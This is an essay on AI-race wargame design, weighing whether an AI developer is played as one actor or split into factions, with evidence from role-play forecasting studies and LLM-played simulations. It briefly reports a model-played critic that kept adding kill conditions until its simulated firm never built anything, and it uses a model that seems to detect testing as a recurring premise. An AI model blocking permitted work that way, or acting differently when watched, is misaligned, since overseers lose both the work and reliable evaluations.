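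Alternatively, the designer can keep the rounds and drop other actors, which usually means less geopolitics. That is a serious loss in a game about an international race. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in all of the Intelligence Rising games. In about a third of the most recent ones, competition for chips led China to use force against Taiwan. Agreements between governments often determined whether a game ended well or badly.

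Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve groups of recurring patterns, and only the one about autonomous weapons mentions an argument among the people playing a company. The list shows how much a designer could lose by cutting other parts of the game to make room for such arguments. It doesn't show that the arguments are unimportant, because the game made no provision for them.

### The case for keeping one actor

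These drawbacks are a strong reason to keep the company as a single team. What happens to the distrusted model depends on what a rival does next month and on whether two governments can trust each other. A game with four teams can explore both in an afternoon, with one facilitator and players who mostly understand their roles. Players who care about the testers' doubts can still argue about them, as players did over autonomous weapons without having separate roles.

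Playing the lab as a single actor also requires fewer assumptions that nobody can support. The main error is that the company runs unrealistically smoothly, and everyone can allow for that in the debrief. Splitting the lab into roles replaces this error with a dozen guesses about who knows what, who can stop whom and how often a threat to resign succeeds. Each guess could push the result in a different direction, and players may take the outcome for a finding about real companies, even though invented detail does not make a game more accurate.

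A designer who cares about company politics can study them in a separate game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think narrower games on particular risks may serve policymakers best. They suggest starting with short decision games and using the results to build tabletop exercises. Four people could spend an hour on the launch of the distrusted model, and China, the rival and the investors would each get a one-paragraph description. The players would learn more about the inside of a company than from an afternoon game in which company politics competed for attention with a war over Taiwan.

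This argument has two weaknesses. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves think a full-scale wargame with many more actors would be prudent when someone can afford it, though they suspect the extra actors might make only a marginal difference. And a separate game about the company cannot show how its internal disputes affect the race. If a resignation at one developer would make a foreign government more willing to sign a treaty, only a game that includes both would reveal it.

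### Teaching, testing a policy and rehearsing

For teaching, one actor per company is the sensible default. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, and its players learn how their plans conflict with other players' plans. Newcomers already have enough to learn without a company's internal structure. A course about corporate governance is the exception, and splitting one company into a CEO and a safety lead gives only 5 actors and 10 pairs, or 12 minutes of talking each. The board can be added in a second session, when the students know what it would oversee.

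An exercise that tests a policy should put its detail where the policy is supposed to work. RAND's cabinet exercises put it all in the government. In the European ones that Shamir and colleagues report, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Splitting FlowGPT's developer into factions would have taken up officials' time without teaching them anything about their own decisions.

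A wargame that tests a law protecting employees who report safety problems needs separate roles inside the AI developer. One player has to be an employee with something to report, and another has to be a CEO who might punish them. Adding a safety lead, a board member and a regulator makes five roles, and the briefing can cover China in a paragraph. If a single player represented each developer, the law would appear to have no effect, whatever its merits.

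Rehearsal by a real company justifies the most detail, because the players already know the jobs. The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario*, a set of exercises from the Australian government, advises that "a mix of roles works best" and requires no technical knowledge. According to the National AI Centre's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026), an hour is enough for a team to discuss a scenario where AI goes wrong, look for gaps in its governance and agree on what to change. These exercises are for businesses that use AI, and they have no opposing players. A developer rehearsing the launch of a dangerous model would want a tougher exercise that uses the real procedure and has at least one person trying to get round it.

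CSER says that leading AI laboratories have run Intelligence Rising, and AI developers account for 4 of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed. When a company rehearses its own decisions, the head of safety may be unwilling to defy the chief executive in the game because the real chief executive is also playing. Swapping roles helps. The chief executive could play the safety researcher, receive the test results first, and see how far a recommendation gets.

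## Can a faction be represented without a human player?

Designers can put opposition inside a company with less effort than adding a player would take. The options range from one sentence in the company's brief to a language model that plays the head of safety.

### A line in the brief

In Contrary Research's simulation, the team running OpenBrain, the leading AI company, gets a briefing sheet that tells them "your safety team is raising alarms you'd rather not hear". Under "alignment debt", the sheet also warns the players that they will be responsible if the next model turns out to have a serious problem.

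The sheet scores the company on its lead in capability, its revenue, its freedom from regulation and its ability to keep talented staff. The talent score starts at 65 and falls when researchers burn out, take a rival's offer or leave on principle. If the key researchers leave, the next model takes twelve months to build instead of four. Employees therefore affect the game, but no score represents the safety team. Players can ignore the team without penalty until the adjudicator decides that ignoring its warnings has led to an accident or a resignation.

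The sheet takes seconds to read, and anyone who has read it knows about the dissent. But it leaves out what the alarms are about, so the players can't weigh them. The phrase "you'd rather not hear" also sets the leadership's attitude in advance, which the players should decide in a game about internal dissent. A better line would contain a request: "Two testers think the model can tell when it is being tested. They want six more weeks." The players would then have to answer, although the testers still couldn't do anything if the answer was no.

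### A dice roll

Intelligence Rising has an internal check, although it applies to a government rather than an AI developer. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, when the US team tries to nationalise an AI company, the facilitator can demand extra rolls. One is an "internal stability" check that represents opposition in Congress. Another sets the government's soft power against the company's and represents the company's lawsuits. The president's team can therefore fail even though nobody plays Congress or the judges.

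The same device could represent staff who might resign. Suppose a company starts with five loyalty dice. Each time it overrides its testers, dismisses someone who objected or breaks a public promise, it loses one die and the facilitator rolls the rest. As in Intelligence Rising, a 5 or 6 is a success. If at least one die succeeds, everyone stays. Otherwise the company loses one unit of its AI talent to a rival, which has a probability of (2/3)ⁿ when n dice remain.

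| Grievance | Dice rolled | Chance of a walkout on this roll | Chance that nobody has left so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 2nd | 3 | 30% | 56% |
| 3rd | 2 | 44% | 31% |
| 4th | 1 | 67% | 10% |

The company can usually get away with one grievance, but probably not three. It could also spend one of its two actions per turn on winning back a die, so the players would have to weigh keeping the staff happy against lobbying or spying.

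These numbers are invented, and there is little evidence to replace them with. A rule in which staff can only hurt the CEO would also get the best-known case backwards, since OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023. An opposed roll, like the one for lawsuits, would work better. When the board tries to dismiss the CEO, it would roll against the CEO's loyalty dice.

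Rolling dice to decide how staff react takes a few seconds and, unlike a line in the brief, makes their opposition uncertain. But it leaves out the argument between the player and the staff. The player can't ask what is wrong, and the staff can't time a walkout for when it would hurt most. Players may also come to treat resignations as an acceptable consequence of their decisions.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that complete nationalisation is acceptable in China but not in the West, and that this often gives China an advantage. They also describe the extra checks as the way facilitators resolve American attempts. The pattern may be true of the real world, but the result partly reflects what the facilitators already believed. Similarly, a designer who writes a resignation roll into the rules can't later report as a finding that reckless companies lose staff.

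### A group voiced by the facilitator

A facilitator can represent a faction that has no player and, unlike a dice roll, can respond to the players' arguments. In Intelligence Rising, teams sometimes set up a joint safety institute or a public-private partnership. These can become organisations that no player runs, with the facilitator adjudicating them. Facilitators have also announced research breakthroughs by outsiders whom nobody plays.

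The facilitator could play the head of safety in the same way. When the CEO's player announces the launch, the facilitator answers in character that the tests aren't finished. The player can then offer two more weeks, ask what the tests have found so far, or threaten to fire the head of safety. This recovers much of the bargaining in Allison's third model without adding a player.

When the facilitator who speaks for a faction also rules on what happens next, players may take an objection from the head of safety as a hint that the launch will go badly, and give way for that reason. A busy facilitator may also forget the safety team for two rounds and then bring it back to create a scandal. It would help to write down before play what the group wants, what it knows and which event would make it act, and to show everyone the note in the debrief. If there are two facilitators, one can speak for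 the group while the other makes the rulings.

### Weights inside one actor

A designer can also give each faction a share of one actor's decision. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University's law school ran a crisis game for 15 defence attachés and other military representatives from 12 NATO countries. ChatGPT played Russia, which in the scenario had anchored a drilling platform with a naval escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe 2026) describes how the institute tried to put Russia's internal politics into ChatGPT's instructions.

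Each Russian institution had a weight, and the Putin regime's was the largest. The defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's did if the diplomatic backlash grew. A penalty for escalation averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Each turn, the model had to produce one national decision and an "Internal Debate Snapshot" with a line for each institution.

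It was a competent opponent. When Norway tried to board the platform, it sent armed coast guard ships, complained to the UN, banned some oil exports and staged media footage, and the NATO players split over whether to keep pushing. But the attachés and four outside specialists on Russia found it too logical. It never made a nuclear threat or a provocative personal gesture of the kind they associate with Putin. Its orders also went through without delays or corruption, and no bad news got lost on the way up, as if the state were "frictionless". The 0.1 adjustments made no meaningful difference to its behaviour from turn to turn.

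A simple example suggests why. In an AI company deciding whether to launch a model, the CEO has a weight of 0.5, the investors 0.2, the safety team 0.2 and the employees 0.1. Each group rates the launch from −1 (stop) to +1 (go). If the CEO rates it 0.8, the investors 1, the safety team −1 and the employees −0.2, the weighted total is 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.38, and the company launches. If an alarming test result adds 0.1 to the safety team's weight, the total falls to 0.28 and the company still launches, because it would take four such increases to stop it.

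Wolfe recommends bigger shifts, such as a sharp rise in the appetite for risk after a humiliation, and these would help. But a weighted total can only produce one decision for the whole company, so the safety team can't leak the test results after losing the vote. To let the team act on its own, a designer would need a separate trigger, such as a rule that it goes to the board once the CEO has overruled it twice.

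The snapshot was less useful than it sounds because it gave each institution only a one-line summary, and the model's output did not have to include the alternatives it had rejected or the reasons. The instructions also left out Russian military intelligence, which Wolfe thinks may be why the model underplayed aggressive covert operations. Nobody ran the same game with people playing the Russian side, so the assessment rests on expert opinion. The model, which Wolfe calls ChatGPT 4.0, was also already old.

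### SIM-1 and the OpenAI crisis

Language models can also play each faction as a separate character. The best-known attempt is *Wargames*, in which the AI entertainment company Fable Studio re-created the OpenAI crisis on a system called SIM-1.

GamesBeat's *Will Sam Altman always win the OpenAI board fight*, published in November 2024, describes a simulation, run partly on GPT-4o, in which AI agents represent people such as Altman, interim chief executive Mira Murati, Ilya Sutskever, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Each agent gets four turns a day, one of them for sleep. On its turn, an agent reviews what it knows, lists some options, picks one and carries it out, perhaps by calling another agent or building an alliance. The designers can also release news to everyone or leak something to a single agent. Another AI agent, the adjudicator, names a winner after each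 round and an overall winner at the end.

In the 16 runs where Altman didn't return, Elon Musk became chief executive once, and Murati sometimes kept the job. In run 15 the adjudicator gave the overall win to Amodei for hiring away OpenAI's staff, which he could do without running OpenAI. The results therefore don't separate who got the job from who did best that week. GamesBeat reports that no other agent won as often as Altman, so the outcome that Fable's researchers called unlikely was also the most common.

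The model had information about these people, which GamesBeat presents as an advantage because the model could use it to guess how they would behave. It is unclear whether the model also had information about how the crisis ended. The researchers don't report checking, for example by asking the model beforehand who won. If the model did have this information, it could have affected the adjudicator as well as the players.

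The simulation also has no agent for the employees, whose threat to leave did much to reverse the real dismissal. The named agents are executives, directors and investors, and they treat the staff as people to poach. The researchers conclude that informal networks counted for more than formal authority, but each run begins after the board has used its main formal power, and the moves they describe are mostly conversations. They also call Murati's agent adaptable because it changed strategy 3.1 times a day. With four turns a day, it changed strategy on most turns, which could just as easily mean that the model couldn't stick to a plan.

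### A simulated firm with an official dissenter

Two years later, Ghosh (2026) gave a simulated firm a formal structure in *Frontier Autolab*. At nine points between 1990 and 2040, the firm has to decide what business to be in. Three departments write memos, and a dedicated critic, the Red Team, attacks their proposals. The CEO decides and records who disagreed. A judge then reveals what happened in history, scores the decision and adds lessons to the Playbook, the firm's memory. Ghosh ran the sequence four times in September 2026, once with Claude Opus 5.5 and three times with Luna 6. In each run the same model played every role, including the judge.

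Nobody yet knows what removing the dissenter (the Red Team) or the memory (the Playbook) would do. Ghosh has planned separate runs without each, and predicts that a firm with no Red Team will change its business more often and more often end up in a lucrative one. The only evidence so far is the differences between the four existing runs, which weren't set up as a controlled comparison.

In the fourth run the Red Team had its own continuous memory, while in the second and third a single conversation played every role. This Red Team set numerical conditions for killing each project, such as fewer than 3 of 10 managers confirming that a problem existed. Every board accepted them. The firm ran small manual trials for fifty simulated years and never built a product. It got the highest average score for the historical periods, 66 out of 100 against 60 to 65 for the others, because the scoring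 rewarded caution and didn't account for what the firm had missed.

Memory may also have mattered. Three firms stored lessons about markets or technology, and each changed its identity at all eight opportunities. The fourth stored only lessons about how to test ideas, and changed three times. Since that firm also had the strict critic, either the critic or the memory could explain why it changed less often.

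An AI wargame with a model as head of safety could go the same way. If the model can set conditions for a launch and keeps adding more, the company may stop, and an AI adjudicator biased toward caution will report a success. A human safety lead would eventually have to choose which conditions to insist on.

The firms also tended to overrule good ideas. In all 24 historical decisions, the judge rated the firm higher for spotting the coming change than for choosing where to build, by an average of 1.9 points out of 10. In the first run, a 1996 research memo proposed ranking web pages by clicks, an idea close to what made search engines valuable. The board kept it as a side project and cancelled it in 1998. This is a believable story about a faction that was right and lost, but the judge decided who had been right after seeing how things had turned out.

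Ghosh tried to prevent hindsight by allowing each decision to use only facts from before its date. The Red Team enforced this rule and the judge marked down violations, but it didn't fully work. Scores rose in later periods while the marks for avoiding hindsight fell (the correlation was −0.58), so the firms may have been remembering history rather than learning from it. The judge also wrote each new briefing, and its choice of true facts could reveal what happened next. One briefing for 1990 highlighted a proposal from the physics laboratory CERN for linked documents, which became the World Wide Web. Some later runs reused company names from the first, so the model had probably seen the first run's files. Ghosh proposes testing firms on an invented history and on events after the model's training data ends, with a different model as judge.

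Although the events in a game about future AI haven't happened, a model may have been trained on published stories about them. If its training data included *AI 2027*, for example, it may follow that story's plot when playing a worried safety researcher at a leading American company. A designer can get some idea of the risk by describing the game's opening to the model and asking what happens next.

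### How closely models match human players

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), the first direct comparison most people cite, compared how experts and language models played the same US–China crisis. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. When the models simulated a team's discussion, the speakers barely responded to one another, which is a serious fault if the discussion is the reason for having factions.

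Models have improved greatly since then, but newer evidence doesn't suggest that they become more like people as they improve. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) identifies two themes in the research, that models reproduce human behaviour fairly well on average and that they become more predictable as they become more capable. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) cites correlations as high as 0.95 between models' answers and the average human answer, but warns that this approach loses the variety between individuals.

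*Not Yet* (2026) gives an example of the models' lack of variety. People and models competed at Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a fixed budget across several battlefields. Here the budget was campaign trips and the battlefields were states. In one tournament, 89% of the numbers the models chose ended in 0, 1 or 2. People's choices were much more spread out, and people won.

Internal conflict at an AI developer often depends on someone unusual, such as an employee who writes a 52-page memo about the chief executive. A model asked to play "an employee" will probably give a decent version of the typical one, who grumbles and stays. A wargame designer can ask for the unusual one instead, but then the designer has decided in advance that there will be a whistleblower.

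Models may also misjudge the stakes, since *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that they are less averse to losses than people are. An employee played by a model might therefore resign on principle more readily than a real employee with a mortgage would. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) explains such differences by proposing that models work out the classically rational choice but leave out the adjustment people make to it. On this view, models are safe substitutes for people only where that adjustment is small, which is surely not the case when a board decides whether to fire a founder.

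*Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton, in which six boards of human executives and one made up of chatbots discussed the same business problem. Human experts and AI assessors scored the boards on eight criteria, and the AI board did better on almost everything. The human boards "hesitated and circled around options", often without using the figures in front of them, while the chatbots reached clear decisions with next steps. The chatbots did worse on the informal and personal side of governance.

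This is a good result for a company that wants advice, but close to the opposite for a wargame. A game that tests whether a real board would act on a warning in time needs to reproduce the hesitation and the unread papers, and an AI board would make the company look safer than it is. Doing well in one meeting also doesn't mean doing well for years. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), two experienced finance professionals scored $152.2 million running a simulated firm, while the best AI agent, a small model called Qwen3.5-9B, scored $78.8 million. Stronger models might narrow that gap.

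Snow Globe has the closest links to working wargamers. In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with US intelligence agencies, introduced it in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) as a way to automate games where players can try anything. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes how In-Q-Tel and the CIA used it in April 2025. Six people played through a geopolitical crisis, each with an AI assistant that had a set temperament, such as "Pacifist", "Aggressor" or "Tactician".

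The assistants kept to their temperaments fairly well. When asked an open question about Ukraine, the Tactician steered its player towards the immediate problem. But in an earlier trial, assistants tailored to individual players had behaved surprisingly alike, and a small model, Mistral 7B, kept drifting towards diplomacy even when its persona called for something else. Larger models often kept to their personas better. In a company game, a weak model playing the safety lead could end up agreeing with everybody. The April game was about people working with AI and didn't test whether the personas acted as human players would.

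Few of the newer simulations test that either. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played 21 nuclear crises against each other with no human players. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, has no direct human baseline. It recommends giving people the same role instructions and eight possible actions. That test would suit a company game, since the role cards for a CEO, a board member and a safety lead are short and the decision to launch takes an hour to play. The comparison should cover how much the groups vary as well as what they choose on average.

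For now, models are more useful for suggesting what a faction might do than for predicting what it would do. In a survey after the April game, three-quarters of respondents said their assistant had proposed a course of action they hadn't considered. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency planning, simulations helped officials more with reasoning together than with forecasting. A designer could ask a model for twenty things a frustrated safety team might try, discard the silly ones, and give the rest to the facilitator who speaks for the team.

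## Does splitting an actor make the exercise a better guide to real decisions?

Nobody appears to have tested this with an AI exercise. The closest controlled evidence comes from research on forecasting. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong studied whether people predict the outcome of a conflict better by thinking about it or by acting it out. Predictions from acting it out were right about twice as often. This is encouraging for exercises that split a lab into factions, but the evidence is indirect.

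### Thinking about a conflict and acting it out

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used real disputes that had already ended and that participants were unlikely to recognise. Each came with a description, a set of roles and a short list of possible decisions, including the one actually made. Some participants read the material and picked the decision they thought most likely. Others each took a single role, stayed in it, and met with the people playing the other roles to negotiate, usually for an hour or less, until they reached a decision or ran out of time. The group's decision counted as its forecast.

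*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three new conflicts and pooled the results for eight. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts. "Guessing" means picking from the list at random. Game theorists specialize in the mathematics of strategic choice.

| Conflict | Who was in dispute | Guessing | Students predicting | Game theorists predicting | Students acting it out |
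|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest | Artists' union and Dutch government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| 55% Pay Plan | American football players and team owners | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Distribution Channel | Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telco Takeover | Two telephone companies | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Zenith Investment | Managers of one steel company | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
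| Personal Grievance | An employee and her employer | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Water Dispute | Iraq and Syria | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses Dispute | Nurses and management | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The students who acted out a conflict were more accurate than both other sets of participants in all eight cases. A single group was still wrong 38% of the time, but the decision most groups reached was correct in seven of the eight. AI wargames can rarely pool decisions in this way, because organisers usually report on one session, or a handful with different scenarios.

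*Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) found that specialists in fields such as industrial relations and conflict management predicted decisions little better than students did. The specialists were right 32% of the time and the students 29%.

Imagining the other side's point of view also did little to improve predictions. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked people to think through how each party to a conflict would see it before predicting the outcome. Over nine conflicts, 27 naval postgraduate students were right 31% of the time and 103 second-year students 33%, against 28% for guessing. Predictions were right 60% of the time when separate people played the parties and dealt with one another.

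### Objections to the forecasting studies

Erev and colleagues and Paul Goodwin, commenting on the first study, suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. So Green added the three new disputes, which resemble ones game theorists had tried to predict themselves. The game theorists did better on these, at 39%, but the students acting them out reached 63%.

Green also studied only eight conflicts and can't show that they are typical. In six of the eight, the researchers wrote the list of possible decisions after the conflict was over. Because they knew the outcome, they may have made the real decision look more or less plausible than it would have looked at the time.

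The studies also come from a small group of researchers. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) defended the first study, arguing that its biases favoured the game theorists and that leaving out any one conflict made little difference. But Armstrong had supplied the role-play results for four of the study's six conflicts, and had told Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if it dealt reasonably with reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong called for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work. Green and Armstrong ran the later rounds described here themselves, so these rounds show that the result holds for new conflicts, but not that other researchers would get it too.

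### What carries over to a split lab

Like the participants in the role-thinking study, a person who plays a whole AI company must imagine how the testers, the board and the chief executive would react to one another, and then act on the answer. A facilitator who speaks for a safety team that nobody plays must do the same. If imagining all the sides is barely better than guessing, neither person's prediction of how an internal dispute would end deserves much trust.

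Three of the eight conflicts took place between people who worked for the same organisation, and Zenith Investment is the most like a split lab. Green based it on a television documentary about a decision at British Steel and changed the names. In each of 17 groups, ten students played senior managers who had to decide whether to buy zero, one or two new steel plants. The real company bought two, as did ten groups, while most of the game theorists predicted it would buy none. But with only 17 groups, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 78%, and the bottom of that range is close to the 35% that students managed by just predicting.

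Green compared people playing with people predicting, which also isn't quite the comparison an AI wargame designer needs. Learning what splitting adds would have required some groups to play Zenith as a single company with one shared role card, and none did.

In a four-team AI wargame, separate people already play governments and companies against each other, which is the feature Green and Armstrong found valuable. Avin and colleagues cite this line of research as evidence that role-play works. The research supports having separate teams, but it doesn't establish how many roles each team should have.

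The researchers also knew what British Steel had done, so they could mark a forecast right or wrong, and the players chose among three to six options. An AI wargame set several years ahead has no known outcome to check forecasts against, and its players can try almost anything.

### A board with different members

The Panalba case, one of Green's original six conflicts, didn't fit the pattern: 84% of game theorists predicted the real decision, against 76% of the groups that acted it out. Green and Armstrong left it out of later averages because it had only one side, the board of a drug company. That makes the case more interesting to a designer thinking about an AI company's board.

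Panalba was a profitable antibiotic made by Upjohn. Armstrong (1977), in *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, had groups of students and managers play Upjohn's board after scientists had recommended a ban. The briefing said that the drug was killing people and that rival products worked as well without the danger. None of the 57 boards in the standard version withdrew it at once, and 79% chose the most extreme option, using legal and political means to stop the ban. When 71 other people read about that choice without playing a role, 97% called it irresponsible, and only 2% said they would have made it as chairman. A survey asking AI company staff whether they would delay a dangerous launch could be just as misleading about what they would do on the job.

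Armstrong then varied the board's instructions, information and membership. When members were told that their duty was to the stockholders and saw only the stockholders' losses, 76% of boards fought the ban. In two other versions, members also saw the losses each option would cause for customers and employees. One version kept the usual directors but told them to consider everyone the company affected, while the other replaced four directors with representatives of employees, customers, suppliers and the local community. Across these two versions, 22% of boards fought the ban and 21% withdrew the drug immediately.

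The board with representatives did slightly better than the board with new instructions, but the difference was small enough to be chance. So most of the improvement came without adding seats. Showing the board the wider losses and giving it new instructions about its duty helped only when done together.

An AI company played as a single actor might become more cautious if its card listed the likely harm to the public and told the players to consider it. But the customers' representative on Armstrong's board knew nothing that the other directors didn't. A safety lead who has seen test results that the CEO hasn't could make more difference.

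*The Case of the Detrimental Drug* (Armstrong, 1980) includes Upjohn's reply that the ban was "arbitrary and capricious" and that about thirty countries allowed general use of the drug. Armstrong also invented some details, including the table of losses, to make the case extreme. The results show how people in a role respond to a clear-cut harm, but the evidence about an AI model that seems to recognise when it is being tested would be much less clear.

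### Why existing AI games can't settle it

Even a large collection of AI games would be hard to learn from, because the same people often design, run and describe them, as the three facilitators of Intelligence Rising did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the accounts. The facilitators had also shared lessons with each other for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had worked separately.

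A facilitator who expects a safety team to be ignored can unintentionally make that happen by ruling that a leaked memo gets little attention. When a lab is split into factions, the facilitator makes more of these rulings, so their expectations have more influence over the result.

The players are also an unusual group. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found most of them by word of mouth, among people interested in AI strategy and AI risk. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on the dangers of AI. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players had expert knowledge of AI or were training to work in the field.

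Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advises that players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent. An AI safety researcher playing the head of safety is similar, perhaps too similar. Such a player may argue from personal conviction and ignore the parts of the role card about keeping the CEO's trust. The player cast as the CEO may be a friend who privately agrees. Because the player told to object already wanted to, a split lab could pause far more often than a real company would.

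Casting may matter less than this suggests. In the Zenith study, Green gave the leading roles in eight groups to students who considered themselves natural leaders or good with numbers. Five of those eight groups matched the real decision, as did five of the nine groups with random casting. But none of the students had professional experience with steel plants, so the study did not test whether casting people with relevant experience helps.

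Poor records add to the problem. Facilitators filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games, on which they described the main events and ranked eleven themes. The themes that Gruetzemacher and colleagues name are agreements between states or companies, military threats, spying and competition for researchers. A form like this could easily miss an argument inside a company that ended with someone giving way. About a quarter of the games also had a report for the client, but it covered similar topics.

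### The missing test

A designer could test the effect of splitting by running one scenario many times, with a split lab in some games and a single lab in the others. The scenario might be the launch of the distrusted model from earlier sections, with a rival a month behind. Every game would have the same facilitators, opening and length. Players would come from one pool, and the organisers would randomly assign each group to a version and each player to a role.

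Several details could spoil the comparison:

- Both versions need the same number of people. If four people play the split company, four should share the single card, or the result might come from having more people in the room.
- The single card should contain everything that the split roles know between them. The Panalba boards show how much information and instructions can do without any new seats.
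- The CEO should have the final say in both versions. Changing the voting rule can change how often a company pauses even when nobody's opinion changes.
- The game is the unit to count. Two companies in the same game react to each other, so they don't provide two independent results.

The organisers also have to write down, before the first game, which outcome they will measure, such as whether the company has released the model by the end of the third round. Otherwise, someone could check twenty different measures afterwards and, even if splitting did nothing, would probably find a "significant" difference in about one of them by luck. Facilitators will know which version they are running, but someone else can judge the outcome from a written record that doesn't mention the version.

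The number of games depends on how big a difference the organisers want to detect. Suppose a single-actor lab pauses in 20% of games and a split lab in 50%. The usual standards are a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The standard formula for comparing two proportions takes the average rate, here 0.35, and gives

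(1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5))² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 38.5

which rounds up to 39 games of each version, or 78 in all. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The last column of the table below assumes the pace of Intelligence Rising, whose 43 games took almost four years, or about 11 a year.

| Single-actor lab pauses | Split lab pauses | Games of each version | Total games | Years at that pace |
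|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 27 | 54 | 5 |
| 20% | 50% | 39 | 78 | 7 |
| 20% | 35% | 138 | 276 | 25 |

The first row may be closest to what Intelligence Rising would produce, since its company teams almost never held back. The last row shows how quickly the number of games needed rises if splitting has a modest effect. Even randomising all 43 Intelligence Rising games would have reliably detected only a jump from 20% to a little over 60%.

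Drawing lots would show that the extra roles caused the difference for these players, but not that other players would behave the same way. If all the players came from AI safety circles, the organisers would need to repeat at least some of the games with people who don't share their concerns, such as managers on a business course.

### Cheaper ways to run it

Seventy-eight full games of Intelligence Rising would take about 360 hours of play, with ten people in each game. Short decision games would take far less time. Each Panalba board of seven players had 45 minutes and role cards of no more than three short paragraphs. Armstrong got results from 319 groups in just over five years, with 33 people taking turns to run the game. He also ran different versions side by side in the same session.

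That approach also makes it possible to check whether the organisers influenced the players. Armstrong ran 26 of the 57 standard boards and other people ran the other 31, and the decisions didn't differ between the two groups. Of 32 players asked, 90% couldn't guess that the study was about irresponsibility.

A launch decision would fit this format well. With four people playing each company, 78 groups would need 312 players for about an hour. Green once ran 18 groups of five in a single session, so a few large classes might be enough. The main drawback is that the format would leave out the race between companies. The rival and the government would be fixed paragraphs in the briefing, so nobody could find out whether a resignation at one company changes what another does.

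Replaying a single decision point keeps more of the race. The organisers run one full game up to the moment when the company must decide, then record exactly what each player knows. They give this position to many fresh groups, half of them playing the company as one actor and half as several. Because every group starts from the same history, an earlier lucky dice roll can't explain a difference between the two halves. The method requires thorough notes, and its conclusion applies only to that position, so the organisers should repeat it with two or three others. Language models could cheaply play hundreds of extra runs, which would help find confusing role cards before people use them but would not help estimate how often people would pause.

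These designs all measure whether splitting a lab changes what happens in the game, but none of them shows that the change makes the game more realistic. If split labs paused in half of the games and single-actor labs in a fifth, either figure could be closer to how often real labs would pause.

Green's method could answer that part of the question, using companies' past decisions. A designer would collect disputes over risky products with known outcomes, disguise them, and have some groups play the company as one actor and others as several. The version that matched the real decisions more often would be the better guide. Players would recognise OpenAI's 2023 crisis, but Green's Zenith Investment case is ready to use. If splitting the company raised accuracy from 35% to 59%, the difference Green found between predicting that decision and acting it out, a reliable test would need about 67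 groups for each version. With ten managers in every group, that is 1,340 people, so the designer should first reduce the number of players per group.
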